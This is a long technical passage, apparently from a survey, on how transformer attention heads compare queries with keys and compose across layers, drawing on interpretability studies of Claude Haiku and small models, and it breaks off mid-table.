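Kamath and colleagues found the closest trained counterpart to the small comparing head when they asked Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence that it did.

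Working backwards from each answer, they found a feature for "plausible properties of things" in the yellow case and one for "discordant statements" in the red case. Both received strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from features for bananas and for nouns in general. These inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite results. However, one set of heads, the concordance heads, carried the inputs in the yellow case, and another set, the discordance heads, carried them in the red case.

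QK attribution explained the difference. The colour features were in the query and the banana features were in the key. "Yellow" with "banana" raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score, while "red" with "banana" did the reverse. The concordance heads therefore attend to "banana" when the colour matches, and the discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't match. Each set's OV circuit then writes the corresponding feature.

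The researchers tested this by changing the queries in the yellow prompt, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the input to these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer, and scaling up several had a stronger effect.

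Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to fit for Haiku to answer "Yes", while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No". People can similarly reject a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because it is far too large, without working out the right one.

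The same heads appeared to check sums. Haiku accepted 18 + 5 = 23 and rejected 18 + 6 = 23. From the token "23", the concordance heads attended more to the second number when the sum was right, and the discordance heads attended more to it when the sum was wrong. The query contained features for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which interacted with the features for "5" or "6" in the key. The model seems to have recognised that 18 and 23 belong to a sequence with steps of 5. As with the banana, there was no clear evidence that it first calculated the right total and then compared it with 23.

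The weights are consistent with this account. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. The sign of the number 4 has the same effect in the small comparing head, which detects equality when the sign is positive and difference when it is negative. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. They do not know how many kinds of property these heads can check, or exactly what the OV circuits use as input.

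Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, had already found simpler comparing heads in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They gave the models short word problems with worked solutions, such as one that adds 5 and 8 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. "Consistency heads" attended strongly from the digits of the final answer to the matching digits of the calculated result. Other heads attended strongly when the digits differed.

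If the models rely on this check, they should miss an error that appears in both places, such as 5 + 8 = 16 followed by 16 apples, and they did. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 12 per cent of such pairs of prompts correctly, although it could complete the sum without error. Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with outputs from a prompt in which the two numbers differed, and the model became much better at reporting the error.

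They also found that the model's own arithmetic didn't help because the correct sum could be read from the residual stream only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Copying information from layer 22 back to layer 1 greatly improved error detection. These heads compare digits written in the text, whereas Haiku's comparison of "banana" with "yellow" requires knowledge about bananas. That knowledge could be in the QK circuits of Haiku's heads, or earlier layers could have added it to the features at "banana".

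### Measuring a line of text

Many texts have a fixed maximum line width, so a model that predicts them has to determine when the next word won't fit. This is hard for a language model because the tokens it receives don't indicate how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. Given prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places by the third line.

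The model has to compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines. It represents each of these numbers as a point on a curve in the residual stream. The curve for the current count lies mostly within six dimensions and twists like a helix. The line width is available at the line-break tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that compare the two. A simplified version with a circle shows how this can work. Place the count $c$ and the width $k$ at angles proportional to their size, and let the query matrix rotate the first by a fixed amount. The score is then proportional to

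$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - c - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The score is highest when the line has $\varepsilon$ characters left, whatever the line's width. If the model represented each number by its size along a single direction, the score would be a multiple of $c \times k$, which does not peak at any particular difference between the two numbers.

In Haiku, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the direction for each count aligns almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

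The first such head that Gurnee and colleagues describe has similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so its output alone is ambiguous. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, so their outputs change most over other ranges. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but the sum of these outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values. The model thus represents the number of characters left by combining several parallel comparisons.

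The count also comes mainly from attention, in the first two layers. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the previous line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the amount of attention on the line break indicates how far along the line the current token is. The OV circuit converts this into characters using an average of about four per token, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, which corresponds to an estimate of 16 characters.

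These heads differ in how soon their attention shifts away from the line break, and the sum of their outputs gives a finer estimate than any one head. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. The heads in the second layer also use the first layer's estimate to refine their own.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on both quantities. Deleting the six-dimensional space for the count from an early layer greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Deleting the two dimensions for the characters left had the same selective effect. In a 42-character line where the next word was "aluminum", substituting the average representation of a different count could also change whether Haiku broke the line.

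In the files that programmers use to compare versions of code, the string "@@" marks the start of a section, and some counting heads attend to it. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, it drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. They tested 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of those that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code or were delimiters. The more attention a string drew away from the line break, the more it tended to change the prediction.

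Attention does only part of the task, and features much later in the model combine the number of characters left on the line with the length of the likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues left open how Haiku derives a single width from several earlier lines.

#### Other models

Attempts to find the same mechanism elsewhere have had mixed results. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested open models on text wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted at most 20 per cent of the line breaks, while Pythia-410m, a smaller model than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64 per cent. Linear probes, which are simple predictors trained on a model's activations, recovered the count with these results:

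| Model | Best R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 6 |

A similar probe on Haiku reached 0.985 after an early layer. In the stronger open models, the counts also lay on a smooth curve. But T-Tech looked for the count, not for the boundary heads, and a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Every line had the same width, so these tests could not show whether the models compare the count with varying widths.

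In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves and rotations in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. The curves appeared when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself, but tasks that combined information across positions gave more complicated or incoherent results. For indentation, Qwen's heads rotated the representations 4 to 10 times as strongly as Gemma's. These rotations largely kept the values in order, but Qwen's rotations for the size of numbers mostly did not. Trained models therefore don't all make comparisons by rotation in the same way.

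### Pairs but not triples

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies the limits of what one attention layer can compare, using two problems about a list of whole numbers. In Match2, the model has to determine for each number whether the list contains another that brings the sum to a multiple of $M$. If $M$ is 10, then 3 matches 7. In Match3, the model has to determine whether the list contains two others that bring the sum to a multiple of $M$, such as 9 and 8 for the number 3, which add up to 20.

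A single head with queries of length 3 can solve Match2, given an MLP before it and another after it. The first MLP places each number $x$ at the angle $2\pi x/M$ on a circle. The score for a pair is then a large constant times

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(x_i + x_j)}{M} = \cos\frac{2\pi x_i}{M}\cos\frac{2\pi x_j}{M} - \sin\frac{2\pi x_i}{M}\sin\frac{2\pi x_j}{M}$$

The right-hand side is a dot product of a query and a key, and it is largest exactly when the pair matches. When nothing matches, a blank token receives the attention weight, like the null position in the small comparing head. The constant has to be large because near misses score almost as high as matches. When $M$ is 100, a sum that is off by one has a cosine of 0.998.

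Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer cannot solve Match3 unless it grows with the list, however powerful its MLPs are. For a list of length $N$, the product of the number of heads, the length of their queries and the number of bits per number must grow almost in proportion to $N$.

The reason is that a head keeps very little information about how positions relate to each other. If the list is cut into two halves, each half contributes only a weighted sum of values and a total weight to the head's output, and the head can combine only those few numbers. This is enough for Match2, because each half can be searched for a partner separately. In Match3, the two partners may be in different halves, and a short summary of each half cannot cover every possible combination. The proof makes this argument precise by using a known result about how many bits two people must exchange to find out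 whether their sets overlap.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obstacle remains even with unlimited numerical precision. In this version of the result, the number of heads, the length of the vectors or the size of the final MLP still has to grow.

Small trained models show the same gap. In *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026), standard attention reached perfect accuracy on Match2 in nearly every run but never reached 90 per cent on Match3. Mechanisms that score three positions together passed 90 per cent on Match3 once they were wide enough. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) found that, in shallow models, a layer that stores a vector for every pair of positions did better on Match3 than standard attention.

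A second layer makes some triples easy to find. If the two partners are always neighbours, the first layer can add each neighbouring pair and the second can use the sums to solve Match2. Sanford and colleagues suspect that language mostly allows such shortcuts, as when a model links a verb first to its subject and then to its object. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the general problem remains hard for several layers.

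#### The cost of comparing

Running-time results also show how much work the comparisons can involve. If we already knew which single position a head should read from at each token, the head would need only about $N$ copying operations for $N$ tokens. Standard attention instead scores every pair, which takes about $N^2$ operations. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that for short vectors, no method can do much better in general, and that computing a transformer with $L$ layers of $H$ heads takes about $LHN^2$ steps, even without MLPs.

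The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproved conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that no algorithm can test whether a logical formula can be true much faster than by trying every combination of truth values. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) uses the same assumption to show that certain problems of finding similar documents, which standard transformers can solve, need quadratic time on any architecture.

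Saha and colleagues use heads much like the small comparing head. Each position holds two strings of bits, and each head stores a third in its weights. The task is to determine whether a string from one position, a string from another and the head's own string ever form a match, meaning that there is no place where all three are 1. Every ordinary position has the value 1, and an extra position at the end has the value 2. In a simplified version where the head attends only to the highest-scoring positions, its output is exactly 2 if there is no match and at most 1.5 if there is one. The values are the same for every input, so the answer comes entirely from the attention weights.

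This is a worst-case result about specially built transformers, and a trained model may use patterns that are much easier to find. But it shows that computing the scores is not always a minor step before copying.

### Does the comparison only steer reading?

Someone who holds that attention only moves information can accept that attention heads compare queries with keys. They can still argue that the comparison only serves to fetch information for later layers, just as a network router looks up addresses only to forward packets.

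That is a good description of ordinary retrieval. When Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the later layers need the name, and the match between aunts is used to find it. In the multiple-choice example, the later layers need the letter B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how a head handles opposites in the same way. In a model trained further to use fewer attention connections, "opposite" features help explain why a few heads attend to an earlier word, and the paper calls their contribution a "routing step".

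The description does not fit heads whose attention pattern itself carries information. The best evidence is the banana steering test, in which Kamath and colleagues changed only the queries of the concordance and discordance heads. The information available at "banana" stayed the same, but different heads attended to it and Haiku's answer reversed. Likewise, a boundary head reads from a line break that contains the line width, but its output varies with the number of characters left, which also depends on the current line.

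These heads do still move something, since a concordance head takes features from "banana" and writes "plausible property" at the colour word. But the features at "banana" don't show whether the stated colour is right. Later layers get that information from how strongly each head attends. The MLPs may well contribute to the final decision, but by then the heads have already compared the two positions.

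A better defence is that such heads may be rare. Nobody has counted them, and the clearest cases come from a few prompts in one model and the consistency heads in four small models. Kamath and colleagues name heads only for their role in the prompt being studied, and expect them to do other things elsewhere. The same head might check a statement in one text and fetch a word in another, so counting heads would not be enough. One would have to measure how often the model's predictions depend on the match itself.

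## Heads that change where later heads attend

From the second layer on, every head reads residual streams that earlier heads have written to. Elhage and colleagues call it composition when one head uses another's output, and they distinguish three kinds. The output enters the later head's values in V-composition, its queries in Q-composition, and its keys in K-composition. Only V-composition amounts to a longer chain of movement, whereas all three should if attention only moved information.

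### Movement after movement

Take one head in the first layer, with pattern $A^1$ and matrix $W^1_{OV}$, and one in the second, with $A^2$ and $W^2_{OV}$, and hold both patterns fixed. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so the two layers together multiply it by

$$(\mathrm{Id} + A^2 \otimes W^2_{OV})(\mathrm{Id} + A^1 \otimes W^1_{OV}) = \mathrm{Id} + A^1 \otimes W^1_{OV} + A^2 \otimes W^2_{OV} + A^2 A^1 \otimes W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}$$

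The first three terms on the right are the original residual stream and what each head would write without the other. The last term is V-composition. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head, because it has the form of a head with pattern $A^2A^1$ and matrix $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$.

The product $A^2A^1$ is also a proper attention pattern. Its weights are nonnegative and each row sums to one, because the same is true of $A^1$ and $A^2$. An ordinary head with this pattern and matrix would write the same vectors. For example, two previous-token heads in succession act as one head that reads the token two places back.

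Anyone who counts a head with a fixed pattern as moving information should therefore say the same of a chain of such heads, however long. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so about 42 million pairs of heads in different layers could form a chain. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads could suit small jobs that don't need an ordinary head's full capacity, such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first person.

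### When the earlier output enters the softmax

For Q- and K-composition, we have to look at the later head's scores. Let $u_i$ be the vector that the first head wrote at position $i$, so that the second head reads $x_i + u_i$. Write $W_{QK}$ for the second head's $W_Q^\top W_K$. Apart from the usual divisor, its score for a pair of positions is

$$(x_i + u_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + u_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j$$

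The first term compares the two original tokens, as in a one-layer model. The second is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the last involves both. Since $u_j$ is a weighted sum over the positions that the first head read, the third term equals

$$\sum_m A^1_{jm}\; x_i^\top W_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, x_m$$

The score for position $j$ now depends on tokens at other positions $m$. The softmax exponentiates the whole score, so the K-composition term multiplies position $j$'s weight, relative to the others, by the exponential of that term. A term of 2 multiplies it by about 7.4, whatever the value at $j$ contains.

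No virtual head can reproduce this. A virtual head adds up residual streams with given weights, whereas here one head's output determines the weights that another head gives to different content. Freezing the attention patterns removes Q- and K-composition rather than turning them into movement, because a head with a frozen pattern no longer uses its queries and keys.

Elhage and colleagues describe attention as moving information, both in single heads and in chains of V-composition, but they exclude cases where one head changes another's attention pattern.

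### An induction head, token by token

The best-known example of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. Given "A B … A", it predicts B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

In the text "A B C A", which follows a start marker, the previous-token head copies each token one position forward, into a part of the residual stream that the induction head uses for its keys. The query at the last position comes from that position's token, A. In this example, a position scores 8 if its copied token matches the query and 0 if it doesn't, except that the start marker always scores 4.

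| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Score from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | (nothing earlier to copy) | 4 |
| 2 | A | start marker | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | 8 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 |

The softmax gives position 3 a weight of about 0.98. The value there comes from the token itself, B, and the OV circuit copies it, so the model predicts B.

If the token at position 2 had been D, nothing would match. The weight on position 3 would drop to about 0.02 and the start marker would get 0.93, although the tokens at positions 3 and 5 would be the same. The head's output thus depends on the token at position 2, even though the head puts little weight on that position in either case. The first head's copy of A never reaches the last position and only affects where this head attends.

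A single layer isn't enough for this method because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A at first have no information in common. The paper's model had two attention layers of one head each and was trained to recall which label had followed an item. It had no MLPs because they were "neither necessary nor useful for the task at hand."

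### The evidence for induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. To rule out ordinary word statistics as an explanation, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token in the earlier copy. The weights were also consistent with the proposed mechanism, in which the OV circuit copies tokens and the K-composition term matches equal ones. Both had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head.

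Elhage and colleagues then measured how much the virtual heads contributed. They saved the model's attention patterns and ran it repeatedly with those patterns fixed. In each run, every head received only the outputs saved from the previous run, so the number of runs limited how many heads in a row could pass information along. Comparing the losses showed that paths through two heads in succession made only a small difference. Because the patterns were fixed, the experiment tested only V-composition, the kind that reduces to movement. V-composition contributed little in this model, while the induction heads relied on K-composition. They warn that virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

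They later corrected their diagram of which heads compose. For each pair, they had meant to compute the size of the product of the two heads' matrices (its Frobenius norm), divided by the sizes of the separate matrices. Their software rearranged the product with a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. The original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. The corrected diagram still shows that link, but it also shows two of the induction heads using a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model had more composition than the paper had reported, and the mechanism was less simple than in the trace above.

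Even when computed correctly, the measure has weaknesses. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that it gives most weight to the few directions that a matrix stretches most. Their alternative ignores the stretching and measures only how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from. In a two-layer attention-only model, the overlap with keys was large for just two pairs of heads, both linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The older measure found only one of these pairs.

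They also found links from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. One of the links to queries connected a head that helps suppress a repeated name to heads that copy names. Among the 20 strongest links to values, only one joined two heads whose roles were already known, so V-composition was the hardest kind to interpret. These results come from the weights alone, so an overlap shows that one head could use another's output, but the model may rarely do so on real text.

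Removing previous-token heads tests whether a model needs them to continue repeated sequences. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight of these heads from Pythia 1B cut its accuracy on this task from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40 per cent. Two other models showed the same pattern, but all the starting accuracies were below 5 per cent, and in OLMoE even random removals reduced accuracy from 4.80 to 1.30 per cent. The evidence that models need induction heads is stronger. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on the sequence task, while removing as many other heads had little effect.

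*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) shows an earlier head influencing which answer a later head produces. It studies small models that fill in a masked token using the text on both sides. In the first layer, one head reads the token before the mask and another the token after it, and both feed induction heads in the next layer. When the two sides suggested different answers, removing either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the answer the other head supported.

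### From the parts to the whole

With its attention pattern fixed, each head in an induction circuit only moves information. It doesn't follow that the whole circuit only moves information, because in the working circuit the first head's output changes the second head's attention pattern.

Freezing both attention patterns would restore the condition, and the conclusion would then follow, but it would describe a different function. With the patterns frozen at their values for "A B C A", the pair of heads copies whatever token comes second in the text. On "C A B A", the frozen pair would predict A, whereas the working pair would predict B. The same inference would fail for a computer built from Fredkin gates, even though each gate only routes its inputs once its control signal is fixed.

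Composition lets a head compare the results of earlier steps, including earlier comparisons. The induction head, for example, matches a token against the predecessor of another token, which no score between two original tokens can do. A defender of the slogan could reply that the induction head does the comparing, and that composition adds nothing to what single heads can do. This is partly right, because even a head in the first layer can compare tokens.

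The fact that the circuit runs an algorithm also doesn't show that each of its heads does more than move information. The previous-token head does the same simple copying whether or not the copy affects where a later head attends. A model can therefore have many heads that only move information, even though its attention layers together do considerably more.

### Identifying the indirect object

If attention can carry out algorithms, some trained models should solve whole tasks with little or no help from MLPs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models on indirect object identification. In the usual form of this task, a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari reduced the prompt to three names, such as "John Mary John", between two markers.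 The answer is the name that appears once. The models had a vocabulary of eight tokens, residual streams eight numbers long, and no MLPs or normalisation.

A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. A model with two heads in a single layer answered every case correctly. There are only 60 possible sequences and all of them were in the training data, so this doesn't test generalisation.

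It also isn't evidence of composition, since heads in the same layer can't read each other's output. The task doesn't even require a pattern that depends on the names. One head could add the first two names and another could subtract the third:

$$\text{John} + \text{Mary} - \text{John} = \text{Mary}$$

Both heads could choose their sources by position alone, so the whole calculation could follow a fixed linear rule. The trained heads came fairly close to this. The first attended to the first two names by position and wrote roughly their sum. The second attended mainly to the third name and wrote roughly the right name minus the wrong one, although its pattern also changed with the order of the names. A model can therefore solve a complete task with attention alone while doing little beyond what a defender of the slogan would call linear mixing.

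Adhikari's other model had two layers with one head each, so composition was possible. Adhikari tested each kind of composition separately by subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy dropped by about 100 per cent for the queries, 93 per cent for the values and 27 per cent for the keys. In the abstract, Adhikari writes that the model composes "primarily through query-key interactions", but the values mattered almost as much as the queries and far more than the keys. V-composition had little effect in the 2021 model but was nearly indispensable in this one.

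### Applying a function to new symbols

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a task that relies more on composition. The input shows that the symbol B stands for blue and D for pink, and that "B S D" produces "pink blue pink". The model has to infer that the function S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. If A stands for red, the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". Functions can produce up to five colours, and every test uses new combinations of functions and symbols.

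The model was an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers processes the prompt and another generates the answer. Each stack had two layers with eight heads per layer. After training on 10,000 examples, the model answered 94 per cent of 2,000 new ones correctly.

Tang and colleagues traced the answer back from an output head that attends to the colour the model is about to output and copies it. For the first colour in the example, the head has to find the colour of the third symbol in "A S B", because pink came first in the definition and D was the third symbol there. Its query contains "third", which other heads computed from the definition. Its keys contain each symbol's place in the question, so the key at "blue" also contains "third" and matches the query.

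The keys get this information in two steps. One head copies each symbol's position in the question to the other occurrences of that symbol, and a second head copies it from there to the colour. These two steps are V-composition. The output head then uses the copied position as a key, which is K-composition, so the information the first two heads moved helps determine where the output head attends.

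To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the positions of two symbols at the start of the path to the keys while freezing the path to the queries. The output head's attention moved from the right colour to the colour it had swapped positions with, and accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent. Shuffling positions at random didn't produce the same systematic shift. Accuracy fell no further probably because two other heads also write colours to the output, and removing any single head from the model made little difference.

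Simple linear classifiers trained on the activations couldn't tell which function was in use. Tang and colleagues infer that the model stores no explicit representation of the function and applies it through the heads' attention patterns. The classifiers could have missed a nonlinear representation, however. The analysis also left out the model's MLPs, based on earlier work on similar tasks, so it doesn't show that attention did everything. The model's method was inflexible, and performance fell to chance when the input was written "S A B" instead of "A S B". A larger model with three layers in each stack had a similar circuit.

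### Learning labels from examples

The most detailed account of this kind in full language models is Gao and Gao's *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three to four billion parameters. They gave each model up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after sentences about pleasant events and "bar" after sentences about unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label.

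In this account, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. Around ninety later heads, the readers, compare the class of the new sentence with those stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match. Readers work like induction heads, but match classes of sentences instead of tokens.

Gao and Gao measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one, in nats. A difference of 2 nats makes the right label about seven times as likely. They separated the keys from the values with two changes to the prompt:

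- They replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label, which lowered the score by 2.87 nats. Copying only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from the changed prompt into the original run lowered it by 2.35.
- They exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt. In Qwen, copying only the values at the label tokens in the same layers reproduced 86 per cent of the effect.

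So the class of a sentence acts mainly through the keys, as K-composition requires, and the label acts through the values. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the score by only 0.08 nats.

Gao and Gao also found direct evidence of Q-composition. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class changed Qwen's score by 1.33 nats, and the outputs of two heads accounted for 0.53 of this. When they held the queries of layers 24 to 35 at their original values, only 0.04 of that 0.53 remained, so those two heads affected the answer almost entirely by changing where later heads attended.

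Other heads help determine whether the readers attend to labels. If no label appears twice, the readers attend mostly to the first position and copy little useful information. A repeated label adds a signal at the end of the prompt that reduces their attention to the first position. Adding this signal to prompts without repeats raised Qwen's score by 0.58 nats. When the researchers removed the signal from the queries of twenty readers, the gain fell to 0.43 nats, so about a quarter of the effect ran through those queries. Much of the rest went through parts of the model that the researchers had not identified.

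These models also contain MLPs, and about 40 per cent of the readers' effect on the answer passed through the late ones. Removing the other MLPs worsened performance by 1.1 nats, even when the labels were arbitrary symbols. Gao and Gao built a three-layer version without MLPs, setting its weights by hand, and it reproduced the matching and the effect of repeated labels. This shows that such a model can exist, but its residual stream has a ready-made place for the class of a sentence. A real model has to work out from the words that a cold soup and a rude waiter make an unpleasant meal. The experiments show that attention heads use the class to look up a label, but not that attention alone produces the class.

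### One comparison across several heads

The composition described so far links one head to another, but in a trained model the work may be spread across many heads. In Gao and Gao's circuit, no single head that wrote sentence classes accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect, and removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that even one query-key comparison can be spread across several heads in the same layer. They studied a small model (four layers, 67 million parameters) by splitting its weights into simple parts. One head in the second layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head and gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. But one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, both active on nearly every token, favour recent tokens in several heads at once.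 Removing that query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part made no noticeable difference.

A second pair of parts makes most of the layer's heads attend more to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, at distances that vary by head. Each head still has its own softmax, so the algebra of composition is the same, but the description of a trained circuit changes. If several heads share the job of copying the previous token, "the previous-token head" refers to a group of heads, and removing one of them may have little visible effect.

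Bushnaq and colleagues call the spread of the parts' weights over several heads "only indirect evidence" of shared computation, and rely more on the removals. Their decomposition is meant to identify parts of the model that one can remove when it processes a given text without affecting the output, but a long enough search found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal changed the output drastically. They have not yet studied how the parts interact across attention layers, so it is unknown whether Q- and K-composition also occur between groups of heads in this model.

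## Experiments that fix or remove the computed pattern

If computing the attention patterns contributes to a model's performance, holding them constant should make the model worse, and more so on some tasks than on others. The interpretation depends on when the patterns are frozen. A model trained with constant patterns can learn another way of doing a task, so its success shows what the task requires but is little evidence of how ordinary models do it. Freezing the patterns of a trained model measures how much that model relied on them. But even a large drop in performance doesn't prove that its heads compute, because a head that only fetches a name will also fail if the frozen pattern makes it read from the wrong position.

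### Training with random patterns

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with different parts fixed at random values. Their MixiT model replaces each attention pattern with a fixed random matrix, so it mixes positions in the same way for every text. Each row of this matrix sums to one, but some weights are negative, so a MixiT head can also subtract one position from another. Their Frozen-QK model fixes only the query and key matrices at their random starting values, but still computes a new pattern for every text.

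| Task (accuracy in per cent) | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58 | 100 | 100 |
| Modular addition | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced brackets | 95.80 | 97.38 | 96.17 |
| Memorising random pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |
| Retrieval | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Repeated induction | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to give the matching value. In repeated induction, it finds the previous occurrence of a token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats the process from there.

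MixiT did as well as the ordinary model on the first five tasks but failed at retrieval, where it did no better than guessing one of the values in the prompt. Such a guess would be right about 13 per cent of the time, because the number of pairs varied evenly from 1 to 30.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to a fixed mixture being linear in its inputs. That can't be the whole reason, because MixiT also has MLPs, and a large enough MLP could in principle work out the answer from a fixed mixture. The existence proof in which attention only averages relies on MLPs doing this. MixiT models of ordinary size evidently didn't learn to do so. On the bracket task, increasing the number of heads from 4 to 256 raised MixiT's accuracy from 78 to 92 per cent, perhaps because the MLPs had more mixtures to use.

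Frozen-QK came close to the ordinary model on retrieval and formed the usual induction circuit. The formula for K-composition suggests how this is possible with random query and key matrices. The induction head's score contains the product $W_{QK}W^1_{OV}$, and Frozen-QK fixes $W_{QK}$ but trains $W^1_{OV}$, so the previous-token head can learn to write vectors that score highly under the random matrix. Retrieval therefore seems to require patterns that depend on the text, but not trained query and key matrices.

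The models ranked similarly when predicting ordinary text. On educational web pages, Frozen-QK's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 12 per cent higher than the ordinary model's, while MixiT's was 2.8 times as high. On Wikipedia, Frozen-QK's perplexity was 34 per cent higher than the ordinary model's. That gap is considerable, although Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive.

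Another model in the same study kept its MLPs at their random starting weights throughout training. It solved retrieval perfectly but was the worst at memorising. In a harder version of the memorisation task, it stored 1.13 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.18 for MixiT, 2.25 for Frozen-QK and 2.98 for the ordinary model. This fits the usual view that MLPs store facts and attention finds things in the text, but it doesn't show whether finding things in the text counts as computing.

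### Freezing some heads partway through training

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the pattern of each of the 144 heads in a 124-million-parameter model varied over 32 texts. They then froze only the least variable patterns, fixing each at its average, which depends only on position, instead of at a random pattern. The rest of the model continued training.

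Fixing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised the final perplexity by 0.77 per cent, and fixing half of them raised it by 2.5 per cent. In a model with a billion parameters, the increases were 0.5 and 2 per cent. Fixing a quarter of the heads after training had finished raised perplexity by 8.2 per cent. The finished model therefore relied on variation even in the patterns that varied least, although a model that was trained further after the patterns were fixed could largely do without it.

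Testing one head at a time would have missed most of this effect. Fixing one of the least variable heads at the halfway point raised perplexity by 0.06 per cent on average. Fixing 36 of them together raised it by 5.1 per cent before any further training. That is more than twice the sum of the separate effects, probably because the heads compensate for each other.

The small final losses may look like evidence that attention mostly follows fixed routes. However, Li and colleagues also tried deleting heads. With half the heads affected, the final increases in perplexity were:

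| Change to half the heads | Increase |
|---|---|
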